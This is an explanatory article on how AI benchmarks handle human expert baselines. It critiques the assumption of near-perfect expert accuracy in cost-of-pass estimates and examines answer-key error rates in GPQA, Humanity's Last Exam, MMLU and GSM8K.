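# Human expert baselines in AI benchmarks: the assumption of near-perfect accuracy, and how to measure real success rates and labour costs

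## Why benchmarks treat their experts as nearly flawless

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks for language models resemble an exam, and a program or a person checks the system's answers against an answer key. Because a score of 70% means little on its own, researchers often report a human baseline, which is how well people perform on the same benchmark. Claims that a system has reached "expert level" depend on this baseline. Yet in many comparisons, researchers test only the AI system and assume that a competent specialist would get every item, or nearly every item, right.

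In an invented item from a pharmacy benchmark, a patient weighs 70 kg, the dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the vial contains 50 mg per millilitre. The test-taker must work out how many millilitres the nurse should draw up. The patient needs 350 mg, so the answer is 7 ml, and the pharmacist who wrote the item enters 7 in the key. That pharmacist is the label creator, a person who wrote or annotated answers in the key. A colleague with the same training who did not help write the item or its answer is a qualified expert. If the benchmark's developers pay the colleague to attempt the item and record what happens, the colleague becomes a baseliner. The colleague's success rate is the probability that one such attempt is scored as correct.

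A person's score is the share of items on which their answer matches the key. The label creator's own answers are the key, so the label creator scores 100% whether or not those answers are correct. If the pharmacist who wrote the key misplaced a decimal point and entered 0.7 instead of 7, the pharmacist would still score 100%, while a colleague who correctly answered 7 would be marked wrong. If several annotators vote on each answer, an individual annotator can score below 100%, but the majority answer always scores 100%. An informative score requires a second answer, given without looking at the key, from a colleague or from the same pharmacist some months later.

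People who did not write a benchmark's answer key can score much lower against it than those who did, even on tasks that need no special training. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 online participants items from nine benchmarks of common sense and social judgement, 30 items from each. The participants' answers matched the key 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, slightly worse than flipping a coin. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. These were lay people answering mostly subjective questions, so the result doesn't show how often a chemist would miss a chemistry item.

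Erol, El and colleagues (2025) give the clearest written version of this assumption in *Cost-of-Pass*, which compares the cost of a correct answer from a model with the cost of one from a person. They ran each model repeatedly on each problem and counted the successes, but ran no such trials with people. Instead, they assume that experts "typically achieve near-perfect correctness" on tasks for which they are qualified, and add in a footnote that the qualified expert is intended to match the benchmark's label creators. Because they set the experts' success rate to about 1, their estimate of the cost of a correct human answer is the expert's pay for the time one problem takes.

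The authors list among their limitations that the assumption may fail for extremely hard problems and in fields where expertise is scarce. They write that a realistic figure would need studies of people that record success rates and labour costs together. Still, the footnote treats the label creator and the colleague as one person, while the pharmacy example keeps them separate. Merging them makes near-perfect accuracy look like a safe assumption. The label creator is that accurate by definition, but the colleague's accuracy would have to be measured.

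### Measured, estimated and assumed figures

A human figure is measured if people attempted the benchmark's items and someone scored their answers. It is estimated if researchers worked it out from indirect evidence, such as pay rates or a contest's time limit, and assumed if they adopted it without evidence specific to the task. One paper can contain more than one kind, so readers have to classify each number separately.

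In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately people answer questions about images. They collected 35,136 responses from 153 participants on 960 items from ten visual question answering benchmarks, and they report how they recruited people, how long each image stayed on the screen and how many people answered each item. In the main online study, every item had two answer options, so guessing alone would give 50%. Participants scored 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question.

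*Cost-of-Pass* estimates an expert's labour cost for each problem but assumes the expert's success rate. For the cost, Erol and colleagues preferred the pay and working time reported by a dataset's creators. Where these weren't reported, they inferred the time from sources such as contest rules and the pay from market rates for tutors.

A more recent estimate comes from OpenAI, which has been tracking how much AI agents speed up its own research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the tasks its researchers give to coding agents by the estimated time a human would take, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), also compares agent usage with human labour costs. Citing this sequel, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents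 now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

The September post, which describes the method, doesn't report how often researchers finish two-to-four-hour tasks, either within the estimated time or at all. Researchers also fail at some research tasks, and some tasks run far over the estimate. Treating the agents' 46% as their share of what a researcher would achieve therefore assumes, without data, that researchers always succeed. The phrase "two-to-four-hour task" encourages this assumption because it suggests that a person who puts in the hours will finish the task.

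The quickest way to tell whether a figure for human experts was measured, estimated or assumed is to look for a number of participants. If a paper states how many people attempted how many items, and how they were recruited, the figure was measured. If there are no participants but the figure has a source, such as a salary website, an exam's time limit or the authors' sense of how long a job takes, it is an estimate. Assumptions are often marked by the words "we assume", or by a flat line at 100% on a chart with no sample size. Some papers print a human score, perhaps 94%, and give no details. Such a specific number suggests that somebody took a test, but readers cannot tell who or how many people did, and should give the figure little more weight than an assumption.

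### Why authors assume instead of measuring

The plainest reason is that measuring experts is expensive. Erol and colleagues put one expert answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at $23 to $29 in a version of their estimates that uses hourly rates from India. Having five experts attempt each of 200 such questions would therefore cost roughly $23,000 to $29,000, before recruitment and checking. Lay participants cost much less. Kang and colleagues paid their online participants $14 an hour, and Ying and colleagues paid $15. Measuring people is therefore affordable mainly on tasks that almost anyone can do.

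Specialists are hard to recruit at any price. Online panels that can supply a hundred English-speaking adults with a computer cannot be relied on to supply a hundred algebraic geometers. In a small field, the people best able to attempt the items may be the people who wrote them, in which case no independent expert is left to test.

Some of the pressure to treat experts as nearly flawless comes from the comparison itself. A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost per correct answer, which makes any average that includes it infinite too. Erol and colleagues added a human expert partly to avoid this. Four of their six main benchmarks had at least one problem that none of the models they tested (from 2024 and early 2025) solved, so only the expert had a finite cost on those problems. The need for a finite cost is a good reason to include an expert, but it doesn't justify setting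 the expert's success rate to 1. An expert who succeeds on one independent attempt in five also has a finite cost per correct answer, equal to five times the cost of an attempt.

The assumption is sometimes nearly true. *Cost-of-Pass* includes two-digit addition, which an adult with a pencil and enough time will very rarely get wrong, so assuming perfect accuracy does little harm there. But calling a task easy is itself a guess about human performance. The picture questions in *HumanVQA* need no special training, yet participants missed about one in five even under the most favourable viewing condition, partly, it seems, because some details were too small to make out on the screen.

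Authors may also need less precision from a human score than later readers do. Kang and colleagues compared their results with three published human scores and noted that the original authors had intended those scores only to show that people could solve the tasks. A rough number is enough for that, but not when someone else quotes it as the level at which machines overtake people.

### How often papers report a human baseline

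*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024, that introduced or substantially modified language-model benchmarks. Reviewers recorded whether each paper presented a human baseline on the task. The codebook lists 146 yes answers and 305 no answers, so 32.4% of the 451 coded answers were yes. The question did not separate measured baselines from estimated ones, so a third is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of papers that measured human performance.

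The number is also less certain than it looks. Two expert reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed 80.5% of the time on whether a paper had a human baseline at all. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the number doesn't cover those.

Kang and colleagues carried out a narrower but more detailed review of the 101 reports behind the benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that handle both images and text, as it stood in January 2026. Forty-nine of the reports include a human baseline. Forty-seven give a number, and 40 of those numbers exceed 70%. The reports mostly omit the conditions under which people were tested. Twenty-eight give a human score without the number of participants. Only one states a time limit for participants, and only one states the screen resolution.

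Kang and colleagues treat this as a gap in documentation and do not accuse anyone of carelessness, but the gap affects how model scores are interpreted. The published human score on V\*, a benchmark that tests finding small details in large images, is 98.95%. On a sample of 96 of its items, with only two answer options, Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% in their best condition. The comparison is approximate, since the published score covers the whole benchmark in its original format and the newer participants could not zoom in. The V\* report is the only one that gives the screen resolution, yet the 38-point difference remains unexplained. A model that scores 80% on V\* is well below people by the published figure and well above them by the newer one.

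*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the broadest evidence on the quality of existing human baselines. It draws a checklist from the literature on measurement, also intended as a guide for future studies, and applies it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Every study in the sample had a baseline, so the review doesn't show how often evaluations include one. It finds that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. Many use too few people, and others in effect give the people and the AI systems different tasks.

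A small mismatch of that second sort can have a large effect. Kang and colleagues had cut their items down to two answer options. When they restored the original lists of two to five options on 192 of them, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Researchers who gave people the short list and the model the long one could report a comfortable human lead that was due entirely to the difference in answer options.

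## What the assumption does to the cost of a correct answer

Failed attempts cost money, so the cost of a correct answer depends on how often the person or model succeeds. If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and is right half the time, a buyer who keeps trying until the answer is right will spend 20 cents on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., ICLR 2026) is named after this expected cost. The paper counts the cost of failed attempts for models but assumes that experts never fail, so its estimate for people covers only the time one answer takes.

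### Cost-of-pass and the frontier

For a given model and problem, C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt is correct. The cost-of-pass, v, is

v = C / R

If each attempt succeeds with probability R, regardless of earlier attempts, the first success comes on attempt k with probability R(1 − R)^(k−1). The average number of attempts needed is then 1/R, so at C per attempt the average cost is C/R. A model that never succeeds has an R of 0 and an infinite cost-of-pass.

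Erol and colleagues estimated R by running each model eight times on each problem, with up to 128 problems per benchmark. They estimated C by counting tokens, the chunks of text AI companies bill for, and multiplying by the price per token. With eight runs, the estimated R is always a multiple of one eighth, so a model that would succeed once in fifty attempts usually gets an estimate of zero.

The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and the human expert. The idea comes from the economics of production, where a frontier is the lowest cost at which any producer can make a given output. Erol and colleagues find the minimum for each problem and then average these minimums over the benchmark.

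Suppose a benchmark has three problems, a model costs $0.25 per attempt, and an expert's answer costs $58.33. The model solves problem A on all eight runs, problem B on two of them and problem C on none. Its cost-of-pass is $0.25 on A, $1.00 on B and infinite on C, so the expert is the cheapest option for C. The frontier cost-of-pass averages $19.86 per problem, and 98% of that is the expert's fee for problem C. The expert's price matters most on the problems that models cannot solve, which are often also the ones an expert is most likely to get wrong.

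### How the expert's success rate drops out

With the expert's R set to approximately 1, v is C, the pay for one attempt. For GPQA Diamond, Erol and colleagues multiply $100 an hour by 35 minutes per question to get $58.33, which they round to $58.

The paper's one defence of this step is that, where it found a range of hourly rates, it used the top of the range "to ensure the approximation of the expert accuracy being 1". Presumably the idea is that better-paid experts make fewer mistakes, or that the higher price allows for a few. This allowance varies a lot between benchmarks. On AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, the range is $45 to $100 an hour. At 12 minutes per problem, the midpoint would give $14.50 and the top gives $20. If the midpoint is the true going rate, the extra $5.50 would cover the failed attempts of an expert who succeeds about 73% of the time. GPQA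 Diamond, which has the hardest science questions in the study, has only a single rate, so the defence doesn't apply to it.

In the paper's limitations section, Appendix D.3, the assumption is slightly different: qualified people always succeed "given sufficient time and compensation". But the cost calculation fixes the time in advance. It allows 12 minutes per AIME problem because the contest gives three hours for 15 problems, and few contestants are near-perfect at that pace. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, a score of 13.9 out of 15 places a student among the top 500 in the United States. A professional tutor might do better than the students, or might need half an hour for the hardest problems, in which case R could still be close to 1 but C would be well above $20. The formula can combine an R of 1 with a C of $20 only if both hold under the same time limit.

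### One GPQA answer at lower success rates

In the available figures, experts score well below 100% on GPQA questions. In a 2024 post for NYU's Alignment Research Group, David Rein, an author of GPQA, reported that experts checking one another's questions gave the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes the checkers acknowledged. GPQA's makers paid these experts almost $100 an hour on average, about the rate that *Cost-of-Pass* assumes for an expert with perfect accuracy. Both percentages cover all the questions collected, before the makers selected the Diamond subset for expert agreement. On Diamond itself, people with PhDs recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

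The table shows how the cost of a correct answer changes with the expert's success rate when each attempt costs $58.33.

| Expert's success rate on each item | Average success rate | Average cost of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on every item | 100% | $58.33 |
| 74% on every item | 74% | $78.83 |
| 65% on every item | 65% | $89.74 |
| 100% on half the items, 30% on the other half | 65% | $126.39 |
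| 100% on 65% of the items, 0% on the rest | 65% | infinite |

At 74% accuracy, a correct answer costs 35% more than the published figure, and at 65% it costs 54% more. At OpenAI's "just under 70%", it would cost slightly more than $83. An error of this size would hardly matter in a comparison with a model that costs a few cents, but it matters more when somebody uses the figure to budget for a team of experts or adds it to a frontier in which the expert's fee is the largest part of the cost.

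The last three rows have the same average success rate but very different costs. In the fourth row, a correct answer costs $58.33 on the easy half of the items and $58.33 / 0.3, or $194.44, on the hard half, for an average of $126.39. Dividing $58.33 by the overall 65% gives only $89.74, because this assumes that every item is equally hard. Unless the success rate R is the same on every item, the average of 1/R is larger than 1 divided by the average R (Jensen's inequality). Dividing by a benchmark-wide average therefore gives the lowest cost consistent with that average.

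Experts' success rates almost certainly vary from item to item, since the same benchmark can include a question about a standard technique and one about an obscure exception to it. Someone who knows only that experts scored 65% overall can say that a correct answer costs at least $89.74 on average, but cannot give an upper limit.

In Erol and colleagues' runs, OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, answered correctly in 73.83% of its GPQA Diamond attempts, and its cost-of-pass includes the cost of the other 26.17%. OpenAI's experts did slightly worse on the same benchmark, but the cost-of-pass for an expert includes no cost for failed attempts.

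### What dividing by the success rate takes for granted

Every finite figure in the table except the first also assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the attempt before it. This is nearly true by design for models, because Erol and colleagues sent the same prompt eight times and relied on random sampling to vary the answers. But a chemist who gets a question wrong remembers the first attempt. If the mistake was an arithmetic slip, the chemist will probably catch it on a second look, so the chance of success goes up. If the chemist has never learned the reaction, another 35 minutes of thought will probably fail too, and R for that chemist on that question is close to zero.

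A single round of answers cannot distinguish these cases, because an expert who slips at random on 35% of attempts and an expert who knows 65% of the material perfectly and none of the rest both score 65%. The first expert can answer any question correctly at an average cost of $89.74. The second charges $58.33 for each answer they know and cannot provide the remaining 35% at any price (the last row of the table).

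Hiring a different expert for each retry fits the formula better. R is then the share of qualified experts who would get the item right, and each new person is a fresh draw from that group. Rein notes in the NYU post that experts in the same subfield can know different things, so a second expert may well succeed where the first failed. Switching experts helps less with questions that most of the field would get wrong for the same reason. It also makes a failed attempt more expensive, because it adds the cost of finding a new expert and having them read the problem from the beginning.

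In the formula, spending also stops at the first correct answer, so someone has to recognise that answer. In a benchmark, the answer key makes this free, but a laboratory that pays an expert for an answer has no key and must either pay for a check or accept the mistakes. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure requires a reliable way to verify answers and that their costs exclude verification. A perfect expert's answers would not need checking, so the assumption removes the cost of checking as well as the cost of retrying.

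Feedback from an answer key would also make retries misleading on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, which has four options. Experts could rule out each wrong answer, so by the fourth attempt they would be counted as succeeding on every question, including those they know nothing about.

### Where o1's $8.07 comes from

*Cost-of-Pass* reports its main results as a frontier for each model, which combines the model with the expert and uses whichever is cheaper on each problem. On GPQA Diamond, o1 has the lowest figure of the ten models, at $8.07 per question, but most of that is the cost of the expert rather than of o1.

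An attempt by o1 cost $0.25 on average. If o1 solved a question even once in eight runs, its cost-of-pass on that question was at most about $2 (eight times the cost of an attempt), far below the expert's $58. The expert is therefore cheaper only on the questions that o1 never solved, which make up at most about 14% of the questions ($8.07 divided by $58).

The paper doesn't state the number of unsolved questions, but it can be inferred more exactly. Erol and colleagues repeated the analysis with pay rates from India, which lowered the expert's price from $58 to $29.17 and o1's frontier from $8.07 to $4.24. Nothing else changed, so a $28.83 cut in the expert's price lowered the average cost per question by $3.83. This means the expert was answering about 13.3% of the questions, or 17 out of 128. At $58 each, those 17 answers add $7.70 to the average, so only about 37 cents of the $8.07 is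 o1's own cost.

The figure therefore depends almost entirely on the expert's success rate on those 17 questions. At 74% the frontier rises from $8.07 to about $10.84, and at 65% it rises to $12.29. Questions that o1 gets wrong eight times in a row are probably harder than average for people as well. If experts succeed on them 30% of the time, the frontier is $26.19, more than three times the published number. The frontier is infinite if the set includes even one question that no expert can answer.

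Erol and colleagues simulated their sampling of the models 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of $8.08 to $9.85 for o1. The simulation accounts for random variation in the models' results but fixes the expert's cost at $58 and accuracy at 100%. Lowering the expert's success rate to 74% is enough to push the estimate above $9.85, so for this figure the uncertainty left out is at least as large as the uncertainty reported.

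### Why experts come out as "100% essential"

Erol and colleagues also estimate how much the frontier would rise if no human expert were available. Their measure, "essentialness", is the saving that the expert brings as a percentage of the cost without the expert. The essentialness of experts is 100% on GPQA Diamond, AIME, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). It is 0% on two-digit addition and on BBQ, a test of social bias, and no benchmark falls in between.

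The definition makes such a split likely. If there is even one item that no model solves, the average cost without the expert is infinite, and adding the expert, which makes it finite, counts as a saving of 100%. The saving is the same whether models fail on one item out of 128 or on all 128. The score can fall between 0% and 100% only if models solve every item and the expert is still cheaper on some of them, which is unlikely when a model's answer costs cents and an expert's costs dollars.

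The 100% score is also a very weak measure of how good the experts are. An expert who succeeds once in a hundred attempts on the unsolved GPQA item costs $5,833 per correct answer, which is finite, so the score is still 100%. If the expert never succeeds, the cost is infinite with or without the expert, and the percentage is undefined. Erol and colleagues write that the full frontier is always finite, noting in parentheses that this assumes finite "human-expert cost and capability". The whole result depends on that assumption, which they did not test on the items that matter.

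Some of those items may have no correct answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found widespread errors in the answer keys of popular benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. When the key is wrong, a correct answer is always marked wrong, whether it comes from a model or an expert. If we assume that experts match the key on every item, we assign an ordinary labour cost to an answer that no competent person would give.

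This explanation seems most plausible for GSM8K. Eight of the ten models scored between 91% and 95% on its word problems, but at least one problem went unsolved in all 80 attempts (eight runs by each of the ten models). A wrong or ambiguous answer key would produce this pattern. But the models may instead have failed a valid problem, since Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems after the keys had been cleaned up. Someone would have to read the unsolved problems to find out. The conclusion that "human experts are essential for grade-school mathematics" rests on very few problems, and may reflect faults in their keys.

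The percentages for families of models rest on similarly small numbers of questions. On GPQA Diamond, Erol and colleagues report that lightweight models contribute 33.7%, large general-purpose models 33.3%, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 49.9%. These are suspiciously close to a third, a third and a half. If each percentage is a share of the cost without that family, the explanation could be that no model solved two of the questions. Removing the lightweight or the large models would then leave one more unsolved, and removing the reasoning models would leave two more. This is an inference from the percentages, but another result supports it. Asking the lightweight and large models to criticise and revise their own answers cut their frontier by 24.9%, which is about what they would achieve by solving one of the four questions left unsolved without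 the reasoning models.

On this reading, the percentages would change only if the expert's success rate changed unevenly across questions, because a uniform change would multiply the price of every unsolved question by the same factor. For example, if experts succeed 30% of the time on the two questions that no model solved, and every time on the one that only the large models solved, the large models' contribution falls from 33% to 13%, even though every model's performance is the same.

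### Which results survive

The assumption doesn't affect a model's own cost-of-pass, which is calculated without the expert. Lightweight models are still the cheapest way to add two-digit numbers. Where a model can do a task, it also remains cheaper than the expert, and counting the expert's mistakes only widens the gap. On the 111 GPQA questions that o1 solved at least once, it cost about 42 cents per correct answer, by the same inference as before, compared with at least $58 for the expert.

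Model rankings also mostly stay the same when the expert's success rate is lower. A lower success rate has the same effect on the frontier as a higher wage, so it favours models that leave fewer questions to the expert. On GPQA Diamond, a correct answer costs $8.07 with o1 and $8.18 with o3-mini, a cheaper model. The figures imply that o3-mini left 18 questions unsolved and o1 left 17, and that o1 is the better buy if an expert's answer costs more than about $44. Cutting the expert's success rate to 74% raises the cost of an expert's correct answer to $78.83 and extends o1's lead to about 27 cents.

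The rerun with Indian pay rates lowers the price instead, and o3-mini overtakes o1, at $4.13 to $4.24. On AIME, o1 drops from second place to fourth. Erol and colleagues conclude that their main interpretation doesn't change, apart from a slight shift towards lightweight models. That seems fair for the broad pattern, but less so for close pairs such as o1 and o3-mini, whose order could be reversed by an uneven success rate even at American prices. If experts succeed only 30% of the time on one question that o3-mini solved and o1 did not, o1's frontier rises by $1.06, nearly ten times its lead.

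How much the assumption distorts the measured speed of progress depends on where experts fail. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the falling part of the cost frontier halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. If experts were equally fallible on every problem, the starting and remaining costs would rise by nearly the same proportion, so these halving times would barely change. They are less reliable if experts fail mostly on the problems that models also find hard. In a hypothetical benchmark where models have taken over 80% of the problems at negligible cost, the total cost falls by 80% if experts are perfect, but by only 55% if experts succeed just 30% of the time on the remaining fifth.

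Without the assumption that experts are nearly always correct, neither the dollar value of the frontier nor the claim that experts are essential is supported. Both depend on the few items that no model, or no model in the comparison, could solve, and nobody has measured experts' accuracy on those items.

The models' scores are now out of date. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows that by September 2026 the best model had reached 95.45% on the benchmark, and o1 ranked 88th with 73.23%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running new ones on it, and Epoch AI, a research group, calls it clearly saturated in *RIP classic benchmarks*. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also dropped remarkably fast.

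As models improve, the frontier depends more on the assumption about experts. The leader on the Vals AI list, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, uses about 7,700 tokens per question at no more than $12 per million tokens, or roughly 9 cents per question. It gets 4.55% of the questions wrong. If an expert supplied those answers at $58.33 each, that would add $2.65 per question, averaged over all questions, or about 97% of the total cost. If experts succeed on those questions 30% of the time, the total is about $8.93 per question, more than the published figure for o1 almost two years earlier.

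## Separate mistakes in the answer key from mistakes by the expert

A score of 65% against an answer key can mean that the expert is often wrong, that the key is often wrong, or that both contribute errors. The expert's mistakes count towards the cost of a correct answer, but the remedy for a wrong key is to correct or drop the item for both people and models.

### One score, several explanations

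An item is sound if it has a single right answer and the key gives it. The key error rate is the share of items that are unsound. For any test-taker,

observed score = (true accuracy on sound items × share of sound items) + (chance of matching a wrong key × share of unsound items)

Suppose an expert matches the answer key on 65 of 100 items, but 20 of the 100 are unsound. If the expert matches the key on 2 of the unsound items, the other 63 matches came from the 80 sound items, so the expert's true accuracy is 63/80, or 79%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of unsound items, assuming that the expert matches a wrong key 10% of the time.

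| Unsound items | Matches on unsound items | Matches on sound items | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 of 100 | 65% |
| 10 | 1 | 64 of 90 | 71% |
| 20 | 2 | 63 of 80 | 79% |
| 30 | 3 | 62 of 70 | 89% |

All four rows give the same observed score, so finding out which row applies requires a separate check of the answer key. Erol and colleagues put the price of one attempt at a GPQA question at $58.33. At that price, a correct answer to a sound item costs at least $89.74 on average in the first row and $65.86 in the last.

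The chance of matching a wrong key is harder to estimate. It is close to zero if test-takers must type a number and the key contains a random typo. On a four-option question, a random guess matches 25% of the time, and the chance can be higher if the key repeats a misconception that many experts share. Models may also have memorised wrong keys from their training data. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2025) compared models' scores on faulty and sound questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In professional law and formal logic, models sometimes did as well or better on the faulty questions, which may be evidence of memorisation. An expert who has never seen the key cannot benefit in this way, so wrong keys can exaggerate a model's lead over experts as well as hide it.

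### What GPQA's 65% and 74% measure

The experts who validated GPQA's questions matched the key 65% of the time. According to Rein's NYU post, GPQA's makers read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had described their own mistake. Treating the key as correct in those cases raises agreement to 74% (65% plus a quarter of 35%) and leaves 26% unexplained.

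The 74% is better understood as a cautious estimate of the share of questions that are sound than as a success rate. A validator who admits a mistake still gave a wrong answer, and the team had to pay for that attempt, so the success rate stays at 65%.

The answer key's true error rate is probably below the remaining 26%, because some validators will have been wrong without noticing. The questions are very hard, and a validator who has never seen the technique a question needs may reject a correct answer.

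Two things could push the rate the other way. A validator can pick the keyed option for the wrong reason, which hides a bad question. Rein guesses from intuition that this is rare, and suggests that writers and validators would have to talk through each question to find out. A validator can also admit a mistake on a question that is itself flawed. On one physics question, the first validator wrote "I made a careless mistake, indeed" and praised the question. The second validator pointed out that its wording was wrong, but the team revised questions only once, after the first validation, so the error stayed in. One coefficient was also wrong, although a physicist later told Rein that the intended option was still recognisable.

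If at most 26% of GPQA's answer keys are wrong and nobody matches a wrong key, the formula puts experts' accuracy on sound questions between 65% (no wrong keys) and 88% (26% wrong keys). The 74% success rate used in the earlier cost calculations falls within this range and would be correct if about 12% of the keys were wrong.

Rein argues that a benchmark with many incorrect answer keys can still track progress up to the level of expert agreement. Above that level, he says, a model's gains come increasingly from predicting the mistakes that question writers make. He would therefore not treat scores above 74% on the full set of collected questions as a measure of scientific ability alone.

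### Why the validators' score on Diamond is not a baseline

Most people who test models on GPQA use the Diamond subset. A question qualified for Diamond if both expert validators matched the answer key, or if one matched it and the other made a demonstrable mistake. This rule was meant to remove bad questions and probably removed most of them. Suppose 26% of all questions are unsound and experts match a wrong key 10% of the time. Two independent validators would both match a wrong key only 1% of the time, and about 0.5% of the questions that both validators matched would be unsound. If experts match wrong keys half the time, because the keys contain common misconceptions, that share rises to about 15%.

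Because of the same rule, the validators' own score on Diamond does not measure their ability. If the validators had guessed among the four options, both would have matched the key on about one question in sixteen, and they would score 100% on a subset made up of those questions. Allowing one demonstrable mistake per question lowers the score somewhat, but it cannot fall below 50%, because at least one of the two validators matched the key on each question.

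New experts would avoid this circularity, but their score would still depend on how the rule changed the mix of questions. In the earlier example, experts always get half the questions right and get the other half right 30% of the time, so they score 65% overall. On the questions that two experts both got right, a third expert would score 94%, because the rule removes most of the hard questions. If every question were equally hard, the third expert would still score 65%. The PhDs recruited by OpenAI, who scored just under 70% on Diamond, did not help select the questions, so their score is a better baseline than the validators'.

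Diamond's answer key now looks fairly reliable by one measure. The top model on the Vals AI list gave the same answer as the key on 95.45% of questions, so the key is wrong on at most 4.55% of them, unless the model made the same mistakes.

### How often answer keys are wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, as they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. This keeps the benchmark hard, but it also favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions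 and nearly all 50 bad ones, so the key error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

Human reviewers then graded the questions, but they did not have to verify the author's full solution. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, later used one of these agents and independent experts to check 321 of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research supported about half of the answers and directly contradicted about 30% (FutureHouse's own figure is 29 ± 3.7%). The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, and chemists predict that it would be a solid.

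The HLE organisers also had students from top US universities audit two samples of 200 questions by solving them in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers' final estimate was that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the key. With 200 questions, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review put the rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

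Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rules for settling disputes. The organisers argue that one reviewer's dissent is not enough to count an answer as wrong, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some answers also come from the question writers' own experiments and are hard to find in the literature. But question writers could earn prize money and co-authorship from accepted questions, so letting them argue for their answers could make the error rate look too low.

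In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs fixed only a faulty worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had a wrong answer key. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a further group of experts chose between them or combined them. One question asked how often a model accepts its own draft when the same model both writes and checks it. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. The reviewers changed this to exactly always, which is right in theory, though an engineer might defend the original.

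After the repairs, models' scores on the whole benchmark rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points. On the text-only questions with a repaired problem or answer, seven models scored 8% to 20% on the original versions and 43% to 52% on the new ones. An expert would probably have scored about as badly on the original versions. However, the reviewers consulted models' answers as evidence, which may have tilted some close decisions towards the models.

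MMLU is easier than HLE, and many of its errors are clerical. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts re-annotated 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They checked in turn whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the key matched the correct one. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but the rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had errors, and about a third had the wrong key. In one of them, the answer marked correct for preventing future outbreaks of Ebola is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. With so many wrong keys, a virologist who scored 60% on this subject might have made hardly any mistakes.

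The auditors did not always agree with one another either, so the error rate they report for an answer key may include expert mistakes. On five error-prone subjects, three annotators' agreement about whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

Reading every item is slow, so researchers at the Stanford AI Lab use statistics to decide which ones to check first. They record which models answered which questions correctly. If all the questions measure the same ability, models that do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given question right, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right may be flawed. Experts then inspect the flagged questions, sometimes after a language model has made a first pass. Across nine benchmarks, they confirmed flaws in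 up to 84% of the top 50 flagged questions. These percentages measure how well the method picks questions to check. They can't be used as the answer key's error rate, because the flagged questions are not a random sample.

The Stanford work also found a third reason for lost marks, which is faulty grading. Of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, about 30 had a flaw, and about 28 of those flaws were in the grading. For example, the scoring program might accept "4" but reject "$4.00". Only about one question had a wrong key, and about one was ambiguous. People can lose marks this way too if the same program scores their answers.

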